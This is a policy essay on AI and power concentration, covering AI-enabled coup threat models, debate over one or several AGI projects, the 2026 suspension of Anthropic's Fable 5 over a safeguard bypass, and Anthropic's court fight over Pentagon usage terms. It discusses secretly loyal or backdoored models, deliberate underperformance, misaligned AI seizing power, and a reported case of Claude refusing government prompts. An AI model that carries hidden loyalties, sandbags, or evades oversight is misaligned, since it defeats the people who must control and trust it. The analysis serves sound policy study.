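A president who wants to jail opponents illegally needs police to arrest them, clerks to process them and soldiers to face the protests. Some of these people will refuse, and others will stall or talk to a reporter. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, various commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Lawmakers got into the chamber that night and voted to end martial law.

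If drones and software did the work of soldiers and clerks, a leader would need far fewer people to agree. Forethought adds that large bureaucracies are slow, which limits leaders even when nobody objects. AI could remove that limit too. Making AI more reliable wouldn't help by itself, because a system that reliably obeys a president will also obey one staging a coup.

Governments might also come to need their citizens less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a country's competitiveness would no longer depend on an empowered and healthy population. His colleague Rose Hadshar argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that even a selfish government has some reason to look after its people, because they work better and pay more tax when they are healthy and contented. She says that reason would weaken if most of the government's revenue came from AI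 companies.

The need for human cooperation has often been a poor safeguard. Soldiers and civil servants carried out many of the worst crimes of the twentieth century, and Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stand aside. But plotters could never be sure who would refuse, and that must have deterred some of them. An army that runs on copies of one model would give plotters much more certainty, because the people who train the model would make one decision beforehand in place of thousands of separate decisions to obey or refuse.

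### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which part of the armed forces overthrows the government, from executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on his own power. AI could help with both, and the three researchers describe three ways it might do so.

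The simplest case is singular loyalty, where a government could train its military AI to obey the head of state personally, with no exception for illegal orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a dictator builds an automated army and police force that never disobeys and puts down every uprising. Officials would not need to hide the AI's loyalty, since they could present it as an ordinary chain of command.

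An AI system with a secret loyalty behaves normally in tests and daily use while serving someone its users don't know about. An executive or engineer at the developer, or a foreign spy, might plant the loyalty. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a disloyal model could pass the loyalty on to later versions, which might be used in the army or the civil service. How serious this risk is depends on whether testers can find such loyalties, and nobody yet has a test that reliably rules them out.

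The third is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have models far stronger than anyone else's, which would give them the equivalent of an enormous skilled staff for hacking, planning and persuasion. Close competition among American developers currently limits this danger. The government's 30 days of early access under June's executive order is probably too short a lead to matter much today, but it could matter more if AI research sped up sharply.

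Davidson and colleagues propose a safeguard against each. They say developers and governments should write rules against helping with coups into government contracts, terms of service and model specifications (the documents that set out how a model should behave). Outside auditors should look for secret loyalties, and developers should protect their models from tampering by their own staff. Developers should also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself, although every extra group with access is another place from which a model could leak.

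Some readers replied that a takeover by AI systems themselves is the greater danger, but one of them pointed out that the two dangers overlap. People plotting a coup would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could hardly use large numbers of people to supervise it, so the coup would also give a misaligned system its best opportunity to take over.

### One project or several

In late 2024 Hadshar and Davidson considered whether Western countries should combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Their paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published as a rough research note, compares one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

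A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. The gain might be modest, since regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators would be a small example if OpenAI keeps it. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computers could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might pool its own computers in response. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

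A merger would leave spies with fewer security systems to break into, and the government would probably help guard those that remained. It would also give spies a more valuable target, so they might attack harder and sooner. A very large project might be less secure than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings. Forethought thinks stealing the weights would become harder but couldn't say whether theft would become less likely. Washington could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

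The case against a single project is much clearer on concentration of power. No rival would have the skill and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Licensing other companies to sell the technology and setting legal limits on the project could help. But officials could reverse those policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

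Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it was very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but guessed that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They said they could be wrong if, for instance, governments couldn't protect more than one project or regulate a race between companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. One reader argued for that conclusion in a comment, on the grounds that each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system. Another thought a merger would slow progress massively, which people who fear fast progress would welcome.

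Many supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway, because training runs will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI. This is a little optimistic, since competition between the two would probably lower prices and reduce total revenue.

The note ends with some compromises. A central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then pass the models to private companies to adapt and sell. Or several developers could stay independent but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Later work tentatively favours spreading control across countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for this. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar has discussed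 an "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that ran communications satellites. No single president would then control the project, but the US would have to share the technology with other governments while Trump talks about winning a race.

### Three developers and an unlawful order

Having several rival developers can protect the public from an abusive government if the abuse requires all of them to cooperate, but it can make abuse more likely if any one of them is enough. Suppose each developer would independently obey an unlawful order with probability 0.5. With a single developer, the abuse succeeds 50% of the time. With three, it succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if the government needs all of them, and 87.5% of the time if it needs only one, because it then fails only when all three refuse.

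These figures apply if the companies decide independently, but the same threat or wave of patriotism could sway all of them. The middle column below shows the results if, half the time, some common pressure makes all three decide alike.

| What the abuse needs | Independent choices | Partly linked choices | Identical choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three developers | 12.5% | 31.25% | 50% |
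| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 68.75% | 50% |
| The only developer there is | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Having several developers therefore protects only against abuses that need them all. A government would need all three to cut an opposition party off from every advanced model, but only one to search intercepted messages for its critics. Having several developers would make that search easier, because the government could ask another if one refused. The Pentagon found other suppliers this year after Anthropic refused some uses of its models. The problem would remain even if the companies were more trustworthy. If each would obey only 10% of the time, a government that needed one of the three would still succeed 27% of the time, compared with 10% if there were a single developer.

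The number of AI developers matters less as their choices become more alike, and three that always decide the same way are equivalent to one. Similar choices make it easier for a government to commit an abuse that requires every developer's help, but harder to commit one that requires help from only one. A law that made all developers refuse to help with abuses would make their choices alike in a useful way, if the government obeyed it.

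The calculation also leaves out publicity. If a company that refuses can tell the public, and this stops the abuse, the government succeeds only if the first company it asks agrees. Its chance of success then falls from 87.5% to 50%. The chance would fall further if other companies could find out about an order that a rival had accepted. Secrecy rules would often keep both the public and other companies from finding out, so the value of having several developers depends partly on what they are allowed to disclose.

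### Unelected company heads

Aschenbrenner's complaint about chief executives also applies here. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, so it is odd to rely on them to restrain a government that voters chose. They might also use AI to seize power themselves.

Davidson and colleagues take the second danger as seriously as the people making the complaint do. A developer's own staff are best placed to plant a secret loyalty, and its leaders get access to a new model first. For these reasons, the proposed audits apply to companies too, and it makes sense for the government to inspect developers while others watch the government.

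A company that refuses a government order is not ruling in the government's place, because the government can still buy elsewhere, go to court or ask Congress for a new law. But if one company were far ahead of the rest, the government would have no comparable alternative, and the company's chief executive could demand a great deal in return for cooperation. Forethought suggests limiting such a lead by requiring the leading company to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model, though this would make leaks more likely.

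Companies also have practical weaknesses as a check on state power. Government contracts often forbid a supplier from keeping data, so the supplier may never learn how officials used its model. The R Street Institute warns that central control would lead companies to focus on pleasing politicians. A supplier that depends on government contracts has much the same incentive.

### Checks that don't rest on companies

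Courts can stop a president, as the steel case showed, but only if someone sues. The steel companies could sue because they knew Truman had taken their mills, but people under secret surveillance usually can't prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law largely for that reason. Forethought proposes that government AI systems keep full logs, which would count as federal records, and automatically report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Someone outside the executive branch would then see the evidence without having to know what to look for.

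Legislators can write rules that outlast a president. American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Pentagon directive that the department could withdraw at any time. Congress could put limits in the defence and intelligence bills that it has to pass every year, and it has more reason to try with Democrats taking over both chambers in January. A president can veto these bills, but Congress can override the veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021. Congress would also need people to check whether officials obey the limits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could do this if it had more capacity to examine AI in national security work.

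Inspectors general are well placed to examine such logs because they work inside the agencies and can often see records that Congress can't. But they are easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

A model specification could take effect earlier than any of these checks, because the model would refuse an illegal order. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson favours systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity over systems that simply obey a chief executive or president. Publishing the specification would let outsiders object to it and compare it with what the model does. The difficult part is deciding which laws a model should follow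 and how sure it must be that an order breaks them, since a model that refuses too readily would be useless to an army.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further, treating advanced AI as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. But a model isn't independent of whoever can retrain it. If the government holds the weights, or can order the developer to change them, it can remove the model's refusal. The specification then protects the public only if a law forbids removing it and someone tests the version that officials actually use.

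Staff who report abuse can tell Congress or the public about such a change. Forethought wants national security employees to have more freedom to speak to Congress. But there would be fewer of these employees as AI took over their work, and automatic reporting can replace them only if officials can't switch it off.

All these checks could also remain formally in place but lose their effect. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and most people are getting richer, but a small group decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what everyone else believes. No one would give an unlawful order, so there would be nothing for a model to refuse or a court to strike down. If voters still cared, logs and strong auditors could help by showing them who was making the decisions.

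A sudden coup leaves much less time. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to remove Yoon from office. Limits on an automated army would have to exist before anyone gave the order. Forethought suggests capping how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and building in limits on where the weapons work.

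## Who decides whether a model is released?

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market before publishing any rules for doing so. No AI statute specified which official could make that decision or what danger would justify it. Officials, two developers and a cloud provider worked out a process case by case over the summer.

### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

The US government used to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. President Biden introduced this requirement in *Executive Order 14110*, issued on 30 October 2023. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the results had to cover whether people could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Officials could learn about new models from these reports, but the requirement gave them no power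 to stop a release.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some developers continued to share models with the government under voluntary agreements.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, after the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including large technology and Wall Street companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it expanded the group to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

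At this stage Anthropic still decided who got Mythos, and the government was mostly asking for access. It wanted more federal agencies to have the model so they could test their own networks. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei on 17 April to discuss the model and other topics.

Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control, which is that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems a little too strong, because a company can think a model is too dangerous for general release without thinking that officials should choose who gets it. But the restricted release made it harder to argue that the government had no legitimate reason to ask for a say.

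### What the June order covers

The order that followed changed several times before Trump signed it. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave officials 90 days with each model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in late May, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* cites media reports that David Sacks had raised objections with Trump personally. The version Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

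The final text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Only cyber abilities count, so a model wouldn't qualify for being unusually helpful in making pathogens.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order sets no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

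Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its public release. News reports often describe them as the period before the public release instead. Mythos went to its first partners in April, and Anthropic released a public version only in June. If the order had applied to Mythos, officials would have had their 30 days before the April release. The order doesn't specify how the period works for a model that goes straight to the public, or what happens if officials find something alarming.

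Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence for new models. This does not ban licences, because section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers. An agency could still require a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. Section 5 also gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finished it around then but didn't publish it. Observers had expected to see it because the order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

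On 4 August in Washington, several large technology companies reviewed the text of the White House framework for testing AI models. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to release it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

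Outsiders know about the framework only from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

In September, a coalition of groups from left and right asked for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Secrecy does give large companies an advantage, though perhaps a modest one. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a newcomer with a strong closed model has to guess whether officials will expect it to come in for review. Most start-ups have no model near the frontier and can ignore the framework for now.

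Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A voluntary American review couldn't have bound Moonshot anyway. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so an American developer's open model arguably needs an earlier review than a closed one.

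### The suspension of Fable 5

The order was ten days old, and the framework didn't yet exist, when the government suspended Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Weeks before launch | Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
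| By 12 June | Amazon warns US officials about a way round the safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A Commerce Department letter reaches Anthropic, which disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with tighter safeguards |

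The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. This let the department act without publishing a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to a foreign person. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice.

The letter also stretched export law, since American officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software running in the United States as an export. Anthropic might have had a reasonable case in court, but it complied and negotiated.

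### Two accounts of the bypass

The government offered little public explanation. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specifics. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the bypass gave access to Fable 5's full cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said none of the testers had found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to such methods probably wasn't possible, and that it relied partly on monitoring to catch people who used them.

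The two accounts disagree about whether the bypass let people do more than they already could with other models, which a test could settle. Anthropic's account is far more detailed, but the company was rapidly losing customers and had a strong incentive to call the problem minor. Officials may also have known something they couldn't publish. Triolo considers whether Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos's abilities, though he doubts this was the main reason. The tighter safeguards in July don't show which account is right, since Anthropic might have accepted them just to get its model back.

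Anthropic also argued that the government's standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is right if the standard was that no bypass may exist, but not if officials objected only to bypasses above some threshold of seriousness. They never published such a threshold. One source told Axios that an agreed scale for rating the severity of bypasses might have prevented the export controls.

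The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. The 2023 reporting duty would have given officials more test results, but they would still have had to decide how serious a bypass had to be before they would withdraw a model.

### How GPT-5.6 was cleared

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next major test of the process. By 2 July, the government was negotiating with the companies over standards for new releases, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. OpenAI held its own talks with officials about GPT-5.6 and then announced a wide release. The next day, Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that there were things to learn for next time.

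Axios described both companies' models as having received "nods" from the government, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Both can be accurate. No law required White House approval, so OpenAI kept the formal authority to release the model. But if OpenAI waited until officials had no more objections, those officials had much of the real authority over the release.

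The denial is also convenient for the administration. If someone later uses GPT-5.6 to help attack a hospital, officials can say that the release was OpenAI's decision. If officials delay a model by raising one concern after another, the developer has no official decision to challenge. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, both for the country and for developers.

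The talks may cover who can use a model as well as when it is released. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

### Why a voluntary review binds

A developer can legally skip the review, but it takes a risk because the Commerce Department can send another letter on the day of the launch. If the developer would lose *D* by waiting for officials and *S* from a suspension after launch, the review is worth joining when it lowers the probability of a suspension by more than *D/S*.

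With invented figures, if waiting for a review costs a company $50 million and a suspension would cost it $500 million, the review pays for itself once it lowers the probability of suspension by more than 10 percentage points. Before 12 June, most companies would have put that probability close to zero, so they had little to gain from a review. Now that they have seen a suspension happen, they have more reason to accept a review, even if officials don't threaten them. A larger business with more customers abroad also has more to lose from a suspension.

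Government contracts also put pressure on AI companies. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced models. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology.

This way of getting cooperation has weaknesses. Developers have less reason to take part in the review if cooperating doesn't protect them, and Anthropic received the letter even though it had let the government test its safeguards for weeks. Even if one agency is satisfied, another can still act. The pressure would also weaken if a court ruled that remote use of a model isn't an export, and it has little effect on open models once people have copied the weights.

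The 2023 duty required companies to hand over information but gave officials no say over release. In 2026 officials have more influence over release, even though companies no longer have to hand over anything.

### How cloud providers gained a say

Amazon had a say over Fable 5 because it knew about the bypass and could reach senior officials with the power to act, though it had no more legal authority over the model than any other company. Cloud providers will often be in that position. They run the machines, may test a model before offering it to their own customers, and are large government contractors with contacts in Washington.

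Amazon had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to want it restricted, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Nobody has shown that it acted for any reason other than concern about security. But a rival could raise a false or exaggerated alarm in the same way, and the developer might not see the accusation. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned only a report that it *believed* was the basis for the directive.

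Triolo expects control over releases to become a matter between developers, cloud providers and governments. With Fable 5, though, Amazon persuaded others to act rather than blocking the model itself. Some of the danger would be removed if a provider that found a serious bypass had to give the same evidence to the developer and a named agency at the same time.

### What other countries lost

Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 without notice and usually had no claim under their contracts. Some businesses used the model in their daily operations and had work interrupted partway through. Their contingency plans covered a supplier's failure, but Anthropic was ready to serve them and American law forbade it. British users lost the model along with everyone else, even though the UK's AISI had helped test its safeguards.

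Allied governments had some warning that Washington might control models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. Other friendly countries resented being placed in the middle tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect, and didn't replace it. The Trump administration's letter in June 2026 at first contained no exemption for allies. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

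Losing access to frontier models matters most for defence against hackers. If the hackers attacking a country have these models and its defenders don't, the defenders will find flaws in their own systems more slowly than the attackers will. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a growing danger more than an immediate one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

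They compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Few countries could build their own frontier AI. The cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power.

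A smaller country can negotiate a guarantee of access, share computers with its neighbours, or run open models on its own machines. Running open models is the most secure option, but the country would be using a weaker model, probably a Chinese one, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next version. Every American shutdown still makes these alternatives more attractive, and so may weaken Washington's hold over foreign users.

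### What a statute would have to settle

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block releases, and it asked for a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to specify at least who decides, by what standard, and how a developer can appeal.

The NSA's director now designates models, the Commerce Department can restrict them, and the White House negotiates but says it does not approve models. A statute could give the decision to one official and require a written reason. That official would need staff who can check a company's claims, which would be hard for CAISI to provide on a $15 million budget.

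The standard for release is harder to write. Anthropic's defence suggests allowing a release if it adds little to what people can already do with other models. This is practical because testers can compare two models directly. But a series of small additions, each justified by comparison with the previous model, could end with a very dangerous model. A sensible law would therefore also need some fixed limits on what a public model may help people do.

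The appeal would have to be fast, because the suspension lasted only 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit would barely have begun by then. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. A judge or panel with security clearance could hear classified evidence within days and compare the government's demonstration with the company's.

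The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would provide a decision-maker, a standard and a hearing. But unless Congress also limits the use of export law, a developer could win its hearing and still receive a letter like the one of 12 June.

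## Can a company limit how the government uses its models?

When the government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was already suing it over a different issue, the right to set the terms of use for its models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

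### From contract to ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

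In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

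Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

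Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

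On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company received the notices the next day. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, and described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the assessment's date, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

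Hegseth had used two procurement laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it challenged each designation in a different court because the laws are separate legal authorities. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### The two rulings

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military bought AI during a war.

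On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which dates from 2018 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might secretly sabotage or subvert a system; an open dispute over contract terms doesn't count | A supplier might manipulate a system, whatever its motive |
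| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Danger from Claude | No real evidence of any; Anthropic can't reach a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new one | A reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |
| Notice to the company | Too little, which violated the Fifth Amendment | Prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
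| Result | Struck down the designation and Hegseth's boycott, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban | Let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The 2010 law requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" and includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That reading is very broad, because every developer arranges how its model behaves. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but found that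 the 2018 law didn't require a "bad motive".

The rulings also have different practical effects. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon may refuse to use Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in military work.

The courts' findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because the same officials made both designations at the same time. Lin relied on what those officials had written. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had complained in an assessment that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulation.

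Both motives were probably present. A customer who disliked the terms might well have stopped using Claude even if Amodei had never spoken in public. Dislike of the terms is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's order that contractors drop Anthropic from their civilian work too. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for that order. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the broadest measures, which the D.C. Circuit didn't have to judge.

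The majority's technical concern was that Claude might refuse an order. Stanciuc reports that, according to the court, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

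Pentagon officials also feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to fail at tasks the company disliked. Testers might miss this, as they might miss a secret loyalty. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. That left the government's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and the company had given it little reason for distrust beyond arguing openly about the contract.

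Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that her dissent concerned the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic didn't meet. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's (2026) *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

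On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept if the majority's reading applies to every company that sells the Pentagon software with built-in restrictions.

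Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. By early December the court had not announced a decision, and the case had not reached the Supreme Court.

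### The supplier's veto and the right to refuse

The government's best argument is that voters can choose and remove the people who command the armed forces, but not the companies that supply them. A commander who depends on an AI system also needs to know in advance that it will work. In the ruling, Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

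The negotiations gave this argument some support. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. If so, a company executive might have had to approve an action in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But the military should not have to phone a company for an exception during a war, and a fixed rule would have been better for both sides.

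Anthropic's best argument is that a company can refuse to sell something without commanding the buyer. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also had knowledge that officials lacked, because Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Even an unwelcome warning that a product will fail at a particular job is useful to the customer.

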